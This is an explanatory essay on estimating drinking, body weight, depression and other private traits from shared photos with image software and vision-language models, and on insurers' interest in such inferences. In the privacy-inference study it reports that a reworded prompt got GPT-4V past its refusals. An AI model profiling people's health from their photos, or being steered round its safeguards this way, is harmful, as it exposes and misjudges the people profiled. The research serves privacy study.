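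The pattern was different for drugs. People who used illegal drugs were more likely to have posted something, but they did not post significantly more often. Among people aged 39 and over, those who misused prescription drugs had 78% fewer posts than those who didn't, which gives a model less data from which to infer their habits.

Bergman and colleagues suggest that sociable people may both post more and have more occasions to drink. People with alcohol use disorder often withdraw from their social life, so they might post less than moderate drinkers. The researchers call this speculative and can't test it with their data. If they are right, a model trained mostly on people who drink a lot once or twice a year would be least accurate for the people a health service most wants to find. It also can't assess people who post nothing, who made up 28% of the sample.

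### What a flag means when few people are at risk

The Dartmouth alcohol model flagged 76.6% of the at-risk people in the test group (its recall), and 68.6% of the people it flagged were at risk (its precision). Precision depends heavily on the base rate, the share of a population that has the trait, and the base rate in this study was unusually high.

The false-positive rate, which is the share of people not at risk whom the model flags anyway, follows from the two published figures. Let p be the share of at-risk people in the test group. The correct flags then make up 0.766 × p of the group. For every 0.686 correct flags there are 0.314 false ones, so the false flags make up 0.766 × p × 0.314 / 0.686 = 0.351 × p. Dividing by the share of people who are not at risk gives

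false-positive rate = 0.351 × p / (1 − p)

In the follow-up, p was 0.55, but that figure includes people without posts, who were less often at-risk drinkers, so p was probably a little higher in the test group. If it was 0.58, the false-positive rate was 0.48, and the model flagged about three-quarters of the at-risk drinkers and nearly half of everyone else. With p at 0.55, the false-positive rate would be 0.43.

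With such a high base rate, a model can have respectable precision without being very informative. If the researchers had flagged all 228 people, their precision would have been 58% and their recall 100%. The F-measure, which combines the two, would have been about 73%, compared with the model's 72.4%.

The next table applies the same recall and false-positive rate to groups of 1,000 people with different base rates.

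| People at risk | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flagged people who are at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 580 (58%) | 444 | 203 | 69% |
| 250 (25%) | 192 | 363 | 35% |
| 100 (10%) | 77 | 436 | 15% |

Where 10% of people are at risk, being flagged raises a person's chance of being at risk to about 15%, and not being flagged lowers it to about 5%. The model therefore provides some information, but more than five in six flags would be wrong. The lower rows roughly match how common real problems are, since Bergman and colleagues cite figures of 25% for binge drinking among US adults and just over 10% for alcohol use disorder.

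The calculation assumes that recall and the false-positive rate stay the same in a new population, but they may not. Heavy drinkers could be easier to recognise than people who drank heavily on two nights in a year, or harder if they post less. Finding out would require testing the model on people with diagnosed alcohol problems.

### Body weight from faces and full-body photos

Body weight should be easier to estimate than drinking because it is visible. For *Crowdsourcing Health Labels*, Weber and Mejova (2016) collected Twitter profile pictures from US counties with extremely high or low obesity rates. Paid online workers first removed pictures that didn't show a single, unobstructed face. Five workers then judged whether each of the remaining 1,339 people was overweight. Weber and Mejova asked about "overweight" rather than "obese" because workers in an earlier study had called almost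 nobody obese.

The workers agreed with each other 89% of the time. They labelled 43% of users in the high-obesity counties and 30% in the low-obesity counties as overweight. Weber and Mejova take this as a first sign that profile pictures contain useful information about obesity.

Nobody knew what these users weighed, though, so the match with county statistics can't show that the individual labels were right. Suppose 75% of the users in the high-obesity counties and 50% in the others were really overweight. If the workers had recognised only 56% of the overweight users and wrongly labelled 4% of the rest, they would have produced the same 43% and 30%. The county comparison would have been right even though they missed nearly half of the overweight users. Weber and Mejova suspect that the workers missed many, since about 69% of US adults are overweight. The workers may have taken "overweight"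 to mean "abnormal".

A year later, *Face-to-BMI* (Kocabey, Camurcu, Weber and colleagues, 2017) used software instead of workers, and stated weights instead of labels. Its data came from Reddit, where people post before-and-after pictures of their weight loss along with their height and weight. These posts provided 4,206 faces with a known body-mass index (BMI), which is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres. A BMI above 25 counts as overweight and above 30 as obese. The software took features from a face-recognition network and fitted a regression to them to predict BMI. On 838 faces held back for testing, its predictions correlated with true BMI at r = 0.65 overall, 0.71 for men and 0.57 for women.

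People and software did about equally well at identifying the heavier person in a pair of faces. But that is a modest standard, since a correlation of r = 0.65 leaves 58% of the variance unexplained. The correlation would probably be lower in an ordinary population, because correlations tend to be higher when values are widely spread. Only 16% of the faces belonged to people with a BMI of 25 or below, while 18% belonged to people with a BMI above 40. The researchers call the tool "noisy at the individual level" and consider comparisons between groups far more reliable.

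They also checked for bias, using 2,000 pairs of one white and one African American person with nearly the same BMI. The software gave the white person the higher BMI in 1,085 pairs, where an unbiased tool would average 1,000. This bias is small, but it matters when comparing groups because averaging over more photos does not remove it.

Newer studies have better weight data. *Digital Scale* (Manichand, Deuber and colleagues, 2025) used 84,963 phone photos from 25,353 members of a weight-loss programme. With each photo, members had to send a picture of their scale next to a randomly assigned word on paper, and staff checked the submissions. The model's BMI estimates from full-body photos of people not in its training data were off by 7.9% on average. The average error was 13% on a separate set of pictures, originally from social media, and fell to 8.6% after further training on pictures from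 that set.

For someone with a BMI of 28, an error of 7.9% is about 2.2 points, enough to move them from overweight to obese. An error of 13% is about 3.6 points, which could place the same person anywhere from normal weight to obese. The programme asked its members for front-facing, full-body photos, and the researchers removed 16% of the pictures before training the model, mostly because the person was too small in the frame. They also discarded selfies and unusual poses. Many photos people share online would therefore fail this filter.

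Under controlled conditions, photos can show more than BMI. In *Beyond BMI* (2026), software estimated body fat from posed smartphone photos of 140 people with an average error of 2.2 percentage points. It was less accurate at estimating how fat is distributed between waist and hips. In another group of 677 people, adding photos to demographic data reduced the error in this estimate only from 0.111 to 0.107, and increased it slightly for the men.

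### Depression and stress from colours and scenes

Depression can't be seen directly in a photo the way body size can, so researchers have looked for indirect signs. Reece and Danforth (2017), in *Instagram photos reveal predictive markers of depression*, collected 43,950 photos from 166 Instagram users, 71 of whom had a history of depression. Their software recorded each photo's average colour and brightness, the number of faces, any Instagram filter and the number of likes and comments. Photos from participants with depression tended to be bluer, greyer and darker. These participants used filters less often, and when they did, they were especially likely to choose one that turns photos black and white.

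The model classified "user-days", meaning everything one person posted on one day. It correctly classified 70% of the days from participants with depression and 48% of the days from healthy participants. Labelling a random 70% of days as depressed would get 70% and 30% right. Using only posts from before the first diagnosis, the model correctly classified 32% of the days from participants with depression and 83% of the days from healthy participants. Labelling a random 32% of days as depressed would get 32% and 68% right.

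Reece and Danforth nevertheless report that their model did better than general practitioners working without questionnaires, since 60% of its positive results were correct, compared with 42% of the doctors' depression diagnoses. But about 53% of the model's cases came from depressed participants, while only 22% of the doctors' patients were depressed. If the model's share had also been 22%, about 27% of its positive results would have been correct, or 35% for the version that used only earlier posts, both lower than the doctors' 42%.

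In *What Twitter Profile and Posted Images Reveal About Depression and Anxiety*, Guntuku, Preotiuc-Pietro and colleagues (2019) criticise Reece and Danforth for grouping photos by day when they had assessed each person's depression only once. The main analysis had 24,713 observations from just 166 people, and one person's days resemble each other. If days from the same person appear in both training and test data, a model can also do well by recognising that person's style. Reece and Danforth report that 43% of the 509 people who began the survey refused to share their Instagram data, so the sample was also selective.

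Guntuku and colleagues treated each person as one case. In one part of their study, 887 Twitter users filled in a standard depression questionnaire, and 560 of them had posted at least 20 images. The best image model's predictions correlated with their depression scores at only r = 0.167, explaining less than 3% of the variance. After the researchers corrected for the number of tests, no single image feature was significantly linked to depression in this group.

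The same paper reports a much higher correlation, r = 0.619, for a larger set of Twitter users who had not filled in a questionnaire. A language model estimated their depression from their tweets, and the image model then predicted those estimates. The language model's estimates correlated with real questionnaire answers on Twitter at only r = 0.12, so the 0.619 mostly measures how well one program can predict another's output. Guntuku and colleagues suggest that such estimates can still be useful for training, since a model trained on them predicted the questionnaire scores about as well as one trained on the scores themselves.

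Grey photos are also not specific to depression. *Utilizing Instagram Data to Identify Usage Patterns Associated With Schizophrenia Spectrum Disorders* compared 34 people who had these disorders with 34 healthy volunteers. The first group's photos had less vivid colours on average, but the two groups overlapped considerably.

Vision-language models can describe what is in a picture instead of just measuring its colours, but so far this has not made photos a good guide to someone's mental state. In *Quantifying the human visual exposome with vision language models*, Rominger, Schwerdtfeger and colleagues (2026) had 106 adults photograph their surroundings when an app prompted them, up to seven times a day for a week. A model rated how green the scenes were in 2,674 photos. Participants who photographed greener scenes reported less stress on a validated questionnaire, but the correlation was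 only −0.21, or about 4% of the variance. The photos were also taken on request, so they show ordinary moments that people might never post.

The researchers then had the model rate the photos on 997 features that earlier research had linked to mood or stress. Up to 33% of the features correlated in the expected direction with how participants felt when they took the photo, compared with at most 12% for longer-term measures. A photo may reveal more about a moment than about a person. However, the researchers also had thousands of moments to compare but only 106 people, which makes weak links with lasting traits harder to detect.

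## What can current AI models infer from everyday photos?

Until recently, a program could estimate someone's drinking, weight or mood from photos only after training on photos of people whose condition the researchers already knew. A vision-language model can attempt the same estimates without that training. It has learned from huge collections of text and images what most everyday objects are and who tends to own them, and it can apply this knowledge to a new photo.

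### One photo, two methods

Suppose someone posts a photo of their newly painted kitchen. The worktop holds a kettle, a bowl of fruit, a small grey device and a box labelled "test strips".

Tagging software scores the photo against a fixed list of words and returns the most likely ones, perhaps "kitchen", "kettle", "fruit" and "box". If the list has no entry for blood glucose meters, the software tags the meter as "gadget" or doesn't tag it at all. A regression trained on accounts of people with and without diabetes might give "box" a small positive weight. The account would then get a risk score slightly above average, but the score wouldn't show that the photo contained test strips.

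A vision-language model converts an image into the same kind of lists of numbers that it uses for words, so it can process a picture and a question together. Suppose a user shares a kitchen photo and asks what it suggests about the household's health. Even without training on the kitchens of people with diabetes, the model can read the label on a box of test strips, connect it with the glucose meter beside it and answer that someone there probably measures their blood sugar and may have diabetes.

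This answer is far more specific than a risk score, but the photo doesn't show whether the strips are for the person who posted it, a relative or a diabetic pet. General knowledge also can't supply evidence that a photo lacks. A model might read a bottle's label in the restaurant photo with four glasses and recognise alcohol-free beer, a detail the tag "beverage" would omit, but it still couldn't tell how often the photo's owner drinks.

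A general model can estimate age from photos more accurately than a specialised one. *The Eye of Sherlock Holmes* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared a vision-language model with a program built to estimate age from faces. With ten photos of each person and a simple prompt, the general model reached 70.2% accuracy, against 56.4% for the specialist. The specialist was at a disadvantage because most of the photos gave only indirect clues to age instead of showing a clear face, but many photos that people share also lack a clear face.

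### The first test on ordinary photos

Tömekçe, Vero and colleagues at ETH Zurich carried out the first systematic test of this ability in *Private Attribute Inference from Images with Vision-Language Models* (2024). They collected images from Reddit, where people post under pseudonyms, choosing forums likely to contain suitable pictures. They labelled the posters' traits by hand, using only the image and, where necessary, web searches. They then read each poster's last 100 comments and dropped any label the comments contradicted.

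This left 554 labels, of which only 9.7% came from images showing any part of a person. The clues were mostly objects. In one dormitory photo, OpenAI's GPT-4V identified a football team's logo on the wall and inferred that the resident probably came from Wisconsin. The model could also mark details too small to read, such as a document on a wall, for a program to enlarge and send back to it.

GPT-4V was the most accurate of the seven models. It matched 77.6% of the labels, once a reworded prompt had got round its refusals.

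| Trait | Labels | GPT-4V's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 128 | 94.5% |
| Place of residence (right country is enough) | 77 | 87.0% |
| Place shown in the image (right country is enough) | 92 | 79.3% |
| Education | 36 | 77.8% |
| Occupation | 31 | 77.4% |
| Age | 82 | 74.4% |
| Has a partner or not | 26 | 69.2% |
| Income | 82 | 46.3% |

This list does not include health. The team deliberately left out more sensitive traits such as mental health, so the 77.6% figure is not evidence that a model can recognise illness or heavy drinking.

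Most people used to have some protection because looking closely at a stranger's photos took time and money. Tömekçe and colleagues spent about 40 hours labelling the images, worth roughly $1,400 at their institution's rates. GPT-4V processed them in five minutes for $12. They also found that the models ranked in nearly the same order on these images as on a general test of visual reasoning. Models have improved a great deal since GPT-4V, so today's would probably do better on the same images.

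However, the test included only traits that a person could infer from the image. A photo with no clue to its owner's income, for example, had no income label. The study therefore can't show how often an ordinary Reddit photo reveals a trait, or how often a model would make one up when the photo contains no clue to it.

*Which Private Attributes Do VLMs Agree On and Predict Well?* (Hrynenko, Baranouskaya and colleagues, 2026) tested three small, openly available models on 8,000 images. The models had to say whether each image revealed each of 67 private attributes, such as somebody's age group, and could answer that an attribute was absent. They did not have to identify the age group itself. The models rarely missed an attribute that a human annotator had marked, but they often reported attributes that the annotator had not.

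Some of these extra reports were correct, because each image had a single annotator, who worked from a long list of attributes and missed some. To find out how many, the researchers re-examined 50 images for each of the five attributes on which the models agreed most (age group, gender, hair colour, spectators at an event, and a partly visible face). In each image, all three models had reported the attribute and the annotator had not. The models were right in 70% of the images for spectators and 64% for age group, but in only 22% for hair colour and 18% for gender. Many of the errors involved statues, drawings and dolls.

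Trusting a unanimous answer from several models is a poor safeguard because they can all make the same mistake. None of the five attributes concerns health. A larger model would presumably mistake fewer dolls for people, but false alarms matter more for health because most conditions are uncommon.

### Clues that add up

A photo can reveal something that none of its details reveals alone. *Rethinking Visual Privacy* gives the example of a patient's wristband, a clinic room number and a distinctive treatment device, which together can disclose where someone is receiving care and what for. The paper sorts visible details into four levels, with faces and passports at the top and names and medical conditions second. The third level includes age, occupation and lifestyle, which matter mainly in combination, and the lowest includes home interiors and personal belongings.

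The researchers used 22 such attributes to calculate a privacy score between 0 and 1 for each of 6,736 images, then compared it with the scores that AI models gave. Without guidance, GPT-5.2's scores were on average 0.20 too low and Gemini 3 Flash's 0.17 too low. When told to treat every face as anonymised, Gemini often rated photos of medical settings as almost harmless, even when its written reasoning mentioned the sensitive information.

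The formula is an odd way to measure combined risk, though. It always ranks an image with a higher-level detail above one with only lower-level details, so no number of lifestyle clues can outweigh a single visible name. Two AI models also produced the labels used to calculate the scores, and people checked a sample of only 65 images.

Several photos of one person can also show repetition, such as wine on many evenings. To study what a set of photos reveals, Liu and colleagues recruited 251 volunteers from 31 occupations. Each supplied ten photos and answered questions about 12 of their traits, including age, income, personality, daily routines and health.

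The researchers' system, HolmesEye, divides the work between two models. A vision-language model describes each photo and then compares the photos in groups of three, looking for links between them. A language model sorts these notes by trait and drafts a profile. If evidence for a trait is missing, it sends a question back to the first model, which searches all ten photos again. The language model then makes its final choice. Groups of three worked best, and accuracy fell with groups of five or seven.

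HolmesEye averaged 90.5 out of 100 with Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in both roles, compared with 79.7 when Claude received all ten photos in a single prompt. Fifty people who could use search engines scored 75.5. They took about 11.5 minutes per profile, while HolmesEye took less than 3.5.

With a single prompt, Claude's score rose from 62.2 with five photos to 72.5 with seven, 79.7 with ten and 80.1 with eleven. But the volunteers had chosen photos that hinted at the traits under study, so leaving out half of them removed deliberate clues. Ten random photos from a phone would probably contain more repetition and fewer clues, so the score might rise more slowly as photos are added.

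### Videos and whole albums

Results from video are less impressive than they first appear. For *The Pervasive Blind Spot* (2025), Zhang, Li and colleagues collected 508 everyday videos that 58 people in China had published online. They had several models and 60 people infer the gender, age, education, marital status, income, location and occupation of the person behind each video. The researchers conclude that the models have "superhuman" abilities, citing, for example, 76.9% accuracy for occupation, compared with 29.9% for people.

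The model with that score, GPT-4o mini, answered "unknown" 96.5% of the time, so it named the right occupation in about 2.7% of all cases. The human judges could also answer "unknown", but they never did for occupation, so their figure includes the hard videos that the model skipped.

Models that answered most of the time allow a fairer comparison with people. Alibaba's Qwen-VL-Plus abstained on fewer than one video in ten for occupation, education, income and age. Counting abstentions as wrong, it was roughly as accurate as people on occupation (about 32% vs. 30% for people), education (38% vs. 38%) and income (25% vs. 23%), but much less accurate on age (37% vs. 56%). Abstaining can still make a model more useful to a snoop, who can ignore the videos it gives no answer for and act on its few confident answers.

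Using several frames from a video raised accuracy by 4.9 percentage points over single frames, but using the full video gave no significant gain. The gain from extra frames was much smaller than the one Liu and colleagues found from extra photos, perhaps because frames from one short clip mostly repeat the same scene.

*PAL-Bench* (Yan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tests what AI systems can infer about people from photo albums spanning one to two years. It uses albums of 50 invented people because a full answer key for a real album would expose its owner. An image generator produced an average of 733 pictures per person, and recognition software turned them into 36,659 records of captions, readable text, numbered faces, times and rough locations. The systems received only these records and had to reconstruct 2,799 facts about the owners and the people around them, citing photos as evidence.

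One such item is the name of the owner's partner. A restaurant reservation in month 3 contains a name but no face. An unnamed person appears at dinner in month 5, then again at weekends and family occasions. In month 10, the same person is in a photo with a birthday card that has the name on it. No single photo would be enough to establish the partner's name. For facts about the owners, the evidence spanned almost twelve months on average, and only about one photo in eight contained any key evidence.

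A language model given a compressed version of the whole album in one prompt recovered 40% of the facts about the owners. The researchers' system, which first identifies the recurring people and then looks for facts, recovered 61%. Even when a fact was right, the photos the system cited often didn't support it, scoring about 0.38 on average on a scale from 0 to 1. The invented profiles cover things like work, hobbies, routines and family, so the benchmark tests inferences about habits more than illness.

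Written words in the photos were the main source of information about their owners. The share of facts about the owners that the better system recovered fell by 26.5 percentage points without readable text, while removing faces caused no comparable drop. Text appeared in 82% of the artificial photos but in a median of only 17% of photos across ten real albums, so real albums are probably harder to interpret.

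The owners of those ten albums each also listed 12 facts about themselves and noted which photos would reveal each one. Of the 120 facts, 101 needed more than two photos, and 94 relied on sensitive evidence. The owners considered a median of 72% of their photos unsuitable for public sharing. Ten people are too few for firm percentages, but an app with access to a whole camera roll can probably learn much more than a stranger who sees only public posts.

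### Priva-See: guesses that people could check

Radway and colleagues tested that kind of access with Priva-See, their app that guessed the traits of 465 phone users. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website for paid research, and gave them $15 each. About half the eligible people declined to take part.

One model drafted guesses from each person's ten photos, and another separately drafted guesses from their calendar, contacts and current location. A final step picked the five guesses per person that seemed most sensitive, specific and likely to be right. The app showed these one at a time, and participants rated how accurate each guess was and how comfortable they felt about it. Afterwards they saw the reasoning the models gave for each guess.

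Participants rated 48.8% of the 2,325 guesses accurate, 16.7% somewhat accurate, 3.6% neither accurate nor inaccurate, and 30.9% inaccurate, including the 17.8% they rated "extremely inaccurate". Of all the guesses, 198 (8.5%) were about medical conditions, 61 (2.6%) about mental health and only ten (0.4%) about substance abuse. The app could show just five guesses per person, and most were about subjects such as location and money, so the low number about substance abuse doesn't mean that phones contain little evidence of drinking or drug use.

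Of the ten health guesses that the paper prints under "mental health" and "medical conditions", six came from the calendar, two from contacts and only two from images. The model inferred one participant's attention deficit disorder, which the participant confirmed, from calendar entries, including one that celebrated two months on medication. In the two examples based on images, the model was reading text from a social media post about trauma and a conversation about obsessive-compulsive disorder. In a further example, a picture of an ultrasound scan and a web page about prenatal care suggested that someone was expecting a baby.

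Photos made up only 15.1% of the models' stated reasoning across all subjects, which also suggests that they contributed little, but stated reasoning may not reflect what a model actually used. In the video study, Zhang and colleagues asked a model which objects had led to its answers, then blurred those objects and asked again. The results supported the model's explanations well for gender but poorly for some other traits. Running Priva-See again without the photos would measure their contribution more directly.

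Participants are in the best position to know whether a guess about their health is true, but they may have been too embarrassed to confirm some true guesses. The ratings also don't measure how many conditions the system missed, because participants saw only the guesses it made. The 48.8% figure is an average over all topics, from hobbies to home addresses, so the medical guesses may have been more or less accurate.

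This also weakens Radway and colleagues' comparison with data brokers, because the brokers' figure covers only gender and age bracket, while Priva-See could select which attributes to guess for each person.

Participants' comments explain many of the mistakes. A third of the inaccuracies were wrong assumptions about income, often because the system assumed that a resident earned the neighbourhood's average income, which is the ecological fallacy again. In 18.7%, the timing was wrong, such as when a guess was no longer true, and in 11.9% the guess was true of someone else. For instance, the system saw a photo of a participant's daughter beside a horse and guessed that the participant rode. These two kinds of error would be especially damaging in guesses about health. An old photo may show a drinking habit that the owner gave up years ago, and the medicine on a shelf may be a parent's.

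Before and after using the app, participants also rated how comfortable they would be giving a social media app access to their data. Comfort fell for all four kinds of data, most of all for photos. In the researchers' statistical model, the odds that someone with average reactions to the guesses would choose a higher comfort rating fell by about 68% for the camera roll, 56% for the calendar, 52% for location and 40% for contacts. The drop was larger among people who found the guesses uncomfortable.

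In response to a final open question, 52% said they would change how they grant permissions and 28% said they would not. These are stated intentions, and the researchers acknowledge that participants may have exaggerated their concern to please them. The study also had no comparison group that answered the questions twice without seeing any guesses.

Participants were somewhat or very comfortable with 66% of the accurate guesses, but with only 27% of the extremely inaccurate ones. When an accurate guess bothered them, it was usually because the subject was private. One participant objected to a guess about a connection to addiction recovery because it could expose acquaintances who were in recovery.

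### Health from photos alone

Liu and colleagues come closest to testing whether a vision-language model can infer health from personal photos alone. Their 12 traits include a general health rating, daily routines and hygiene habits. On these three, their HolmesEye system scored 87.8, 87.9 and 93.7 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while human judges averaged 78.9.

These scores gave partial credit for near misses, so they don't show the percentage of people whom the system classified correctly. Suppose health had five grades and an answer lost 25 points out of 100 for each grade of error. Answering "average" for everyone would then earn 100 points for people in the middle grade, 75 for those one grade away and 50 for those at the extremes. If 40% of people rated their health as average, 50% were one grade away and 10% were at the extremes, this answer would score 82.5 without using any photos. Liu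 and colleagues compared HolmesEye with single models and with people, but not with a constant answer like this.

The photos were also not a random sample, because the researchers asked volunteers to pick pictures that subtly reflected their traits. The researchers then checked that the pictures matched the volunteers' answers and asked them about any inconsistencies. Some volunteers replaced their own photos with similar public ones. The result therefore suggests that a model can detect hints about health when someone has included them, but it does not show how often ordinary posts contain such hints. Other health tests of these models, such as those on stress and calorie intake, used photos from organised studies instead of photos people had chosen to share.

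Inferences about drinking and inactivity are harder to test than those about illness because a photo seldom contains enough evidence to confirm them. In *Rethinking Visual Privacy*, annotators agreed more than 90% of the time on whether an image revealed medical information. They agreed only 55–68% of the time on more subjective attributes, including lifestyle, when random yes-or-no answers would agree about half the time. To check a model's inference about someone's drinking, a researcher therefore has to ask that person rather than rely on annotators.

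In a 2018 test by Dartmouth researchers, a model using only images did barely better than guessing. No one appears to have repeated the test with a current vision-language model, so it is unknown whether better image recognition and general knowledge would improve accuracy much, or whether the photos don't contain the necessary information.

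## What good and what harm can these inferences do?

Researchers who estimate health from photos usually begin by pointing out the weaknesses of other methods. Garimella and colleagues say that pooling data from doctors and pharmacies is slow and costly, and that surveys rarely cover many aspects of a person's life at once. They argue that better data would let health officials find the groups most affected by "lifestyle" diseases, learn how people's surroundings contribute, and check whether a campaign is working. Photos and their labels can also show attitudes to food at little cost. For example, Ofli and colleagues found lower obesity rates in places where people wrote #delicious under pictures that image-recognition software identified as sake.

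The speed of using photos is not much of an advantage for tracking drinking, since Garimella and colleagues say that delays are not a problem in tracking lifestyle diseases. A stronger argument for photos is that people tend to under-report their drinking, but the county models were trained on survey answers and so inherit this error. A model trained on alcohol sales or hospital admissions might avoid it, though both measures also have gaps.

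A health department could use county estimates to decide where to send alcohol counsellors. However, Ofli and colleagues had enough posts for only about one county in sixteen. A department that relied on such data would have no estimates for the other counties, which may well include some of those that most need counsellors.

The argument for identifying individuals with a substance use disorder is that few of them get treatment. Bergman and colleagues cite figures that 10% seek specialist treatment and that 95% of the rest don't think they need it. Out of 100 people with a disorder, then, about 85 see no need for treatment and only four or five see a need but don't seek it, so a screening tool would mostly reach people who don't want treatment. Bergman and colleagues see this as a reason to offer them something lighter, such as information on reducing the harm from drinking.

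People who have already asked for help may be a more promising group. Bergman and colleagues describe two studies of a smartphone app for people in recovery, some of whom had just left residential treatment. In one, the words people used in the app's forum predicted binge drinking months later. In the other, software identified posts about recovery problems, defined by what the forum's moderators thought called for concern or action. Both studies used text, but a forum could try the same with photos, and its members would have some reason to want a moderator to notice signs of trouble.

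The harm from a false alarm depends on what it leads to. Where risky drinking is uncommon, most of the Dartmouth alcohol model's flags would be wrong. These errors matter little if a flag only prompts an optional questionnaire that takes a minute, but if it raises someone's insurance premium, they may overpay for years.

Garimella and colleagues aimed to test feasibility, and they do not report that any health agency used their estimates. Bergman and colleagues describe pairing detection with help as a future step, once detection is reliable enough. It is unclear whether any agency has since acted on estimates from shared photos.

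### How people could be harmed

A correct inference harms a person when it reaches someone they wanted to keep it from. Suppose a platform infers that a user drinks heavily and tries to help by showing them an advert for a treatment clinic. If the advert appears on a computer the family shares, the family learns about the drinking.

Inferences can hurt people even when the trait is visible to anyone who meets them. Kocabey and colleagues cite research that links obesity to lower income, partly because of discrimination. They also cite evidence that health professionals tend to stop looking for explanations other than weight when a patient is overweight. Software that estimates weight from a profile picture would let an employer discriminate before the interview.

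Wrong inferences do harm when someone acts on them, and people can't correct an inference they don't know about. An insurer might treat a photo of a restaurant table with four glasses as evidence of heavy drinking, even if the person who posted it drank water. Someone who runs every morning but photographs only meals might look inactive. Old photos can also mislead. An underwriter quoted in InsuranceNewsNet's *AI, novel data sources move underwriting into the 21st century* warns that social media leaves too many openings for misinterpretation and that "risks change".

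Inferences from photos can also give a whole place an undeserved reputation. The 2016 estimates made Hamilton, Tennessee, look less healthy than it was, based on photos that residents and visitors took at restaurants. If a company had used those estimates to choose where to open an office, Hamilton could have lost jobs.

Finally, people who know that someone is looking for signs of drinking may change what they post. Many would only post fewer party pictures, but people in recovery who turn to social media for help could lose a source of support if fear of monitoring drove them away. Bergman and colleagues cite a national US survey of adults who had resolved a substance use problem, in which the youngest were the most likely to have used online resources for it, including social media.

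Self-censorship would also make the data misleading. If heavy drinkers start keeping bottles out of their pictures and moderate drinkers don't, photos of bottles will come to indicate moderate drinking. It is hard to say how many people would do this. The Priva-See participants who planned to change their habits were talking about app permissions, not about what they post.

### What insurers and others have done

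Companies already use people's photos against them without AI. PropertyCasualty360's *Nearly half of disputed claims are flagged by social media surveillance* (2025) describes two US injury lawsuits. In Romano v. Steelcase, a woman claimed that permanent injuries confined her to her home. The defence asked for access to her private Facebook and MySpace accounts, saying her posts showed a lifestyle inconsistent with her claim, and the court allowed it. In Nucci v. Target, a case about a fall, the court ruled that privacy rights don't protect social media photos relevant to the case.

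Photos can be good evidence in these disputes about physical activity. A picture of someone on a beach refutes the claim that they never leave the house. It is much weaker evidence about pain, because it doesn't show how long the person stood there or how they felt the next day.

The evidence on drinking is weaker. According to The Blaze's *What you post online could impact your insurance rates, experts say*, an insurance executive told a television station that claims staff look for pictures of people drinking and smoking. The remark suggests that this happens, but it includes no example of anyone losing a claim because of it.

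The best evidence on setting prices comes from New York, where the state's financial regulator spent 18 months asking 160 life insurers about their methods. Mayer Brown's *An Unconventional Circular Letter* (2019), a law firm's summary, reports that the regulator found models that "purport to make predictions" about health from social media use and from how people look in photographs. Use appears to have been limited, though. Scism's *New York Insurers Can Evaluate Your Social Media Use* (2019) reports that vendors were offering insurers data on how people look in photographs. According to a person familiar with the findings, only one of the 160 insurers said it was using social media, retail purchases or internet activity to assess applicants.

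Insurers had practical reasons not to use such data. A McKinsey consultant told Scism that nobody had yet shown it to be accurate enough for the purpose. More than 30 insurers were instead using a LexisNexis Risk Solutions model based on driving, court, property and other records, and no social media data.

That investigation took place before vision-language models made it cheap to analyse photos, so its figures may be out of date. Interest in AI had grown by 2023, but fewer than half of the 179 life insurers that state regulators surveyed that year said they were applying AI to their life insurance business in any way, according to the NAIC's *Life Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results*.

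Vendors promise much more than insurers admit to using. Majesco's *How insurers can use social media data in underwriting* suggests that software could examine clients' photos and videos for their eating, exercise and smoking habits, but advises caution about using social media for underwriting. Ferretly, which screens social media accounts, advertises insights into people's lifestyles to price insurance more accurately. United Policyholders' *How your selfie could affect your life insurance* describes a tool from the company Lapetus that estimates an applicant's body-mass index and speed of ageing from a selfie. Several of the largest life insurers declined to comment on it. Unlike someone whose social media is screened without their knowledge, an applicant who sends in a selfie knows that the insurer will look at it.

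Insurers use AI to look for alcohol in social media posts, but the known example concerns bars. *Insurers look beyond efficiency to risk management in AI use* (Wilkinson, February 2026) describes a monitoring tool from the company Visualping. The company's chief executive says insurers use it to check the public posts of bars and restaurants for free shots, indoor sparklers and mechanical bulls, and that the results can affect whether and how they renew a policy. Detecting a bar's own advertisement for free shots requires much less inference than judging a customer's drinking from a photo of a glass.

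None of these sources describes a case in which software inferred someone's drinking from photos and an insurer then used this against them. The evidence is much less clear for employers, advertisers, data brokers and police. Crawford and Paglen (2019) write in *Excavating AI* that face- and emotion-recognition systems have spread to hiring and airport security, but they give no example of an employer or a police force estimating how much someone drinks. They also point out that people rarely see how AI systems classify them. An applicant who doesn't get a job would have no way of knowing that a party photo was the reason, so the lack of known cases is weak evidence that this doesn't happen.

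### Where labels such as "drunkard" come from

Imagga, the tagging service used in the 2016 county study, had the tag "drunkard". Garimella and colleagues list it as an example of an action, but it is a judgement of character. A photo can show a man holding a bottle, but not that he is habitually drunk. "Caucasian" was among Imagga's ten most common tags.

The study doesn't give the source of Imagga's words, but the history of ImageNet shows how words like these can end up in such a system. ImageNet is a collection of more than 14 million labelled images that researchers have widely used to train image-recognition software. In 2009 the ImageNet team took its vocabulary from WordNet, a database of English that psychologists and linguists at Princeton University had begun building in 1985. WordNet groups synonyms together, and one group is "alcoholic, alky, dipsomaniac, boozer, lush, soaker,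 souse".

According to *Towards Fairer Datasets* (Yang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019), the team then dropped groups whose WordNet definitions marked them as offensive or derogatory, but this missed many other offensive ones. A program searched the web for pictures of each remaining group, using search engines that at the time relied mostly on captions or tags. More than 50,000 paid online workers checked whether the pictures matched the labels. This is how a picture of a young man drinking beer was labelled "alcoholic", although the process didn't require anyone to know how much he drank.

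The team accepted only images on which workers largely agreed, but when a label describes something invisible, requiring agreement can make the images less representative. Yang and colleagues give the example of "Bahamian", for which the pictures mostly showed people in traditional costume because search engines returned those pictures and workers agreed on them. Bahamians wear that costume only on special occasions. Workers would probably agree most easily on the label "alcoholic" for pictures of someone holding a drink, though most people who hold a drink are not alcoholics.

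Besides the insulting words, Crawford and Paglen object that ImageNet's categories for people imply that alcoholics, "losers" or "kleptomaniacs" have a common look that software can learn. They compare this to physiognomy, the pseudoscience of reading character from faces. To show the result, they trained a model only on these categories and put it online as ImageNet Roulette, where people could upload a photo and see how the model labeled them.

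By then, Yang and colleagues had been reviewing the categories for a year. In January 2019 they disabled downloads of the full dataset, apart from the 1,000 categories used in an annual recognition contest. In September they announced that 1,593 of the 2,832 person categories were offensive, either always or in some contexts. They planned to remove these along with 600,040 images, about half the images in the person categories. They also had online workers rate, on a scale from 1 to 5, how easily 2,394 of the categories brought an image to mind. Only 219 scored above 4. According to ImageNet (2021), the team eventually removed 2,702 categories, leaving 130.

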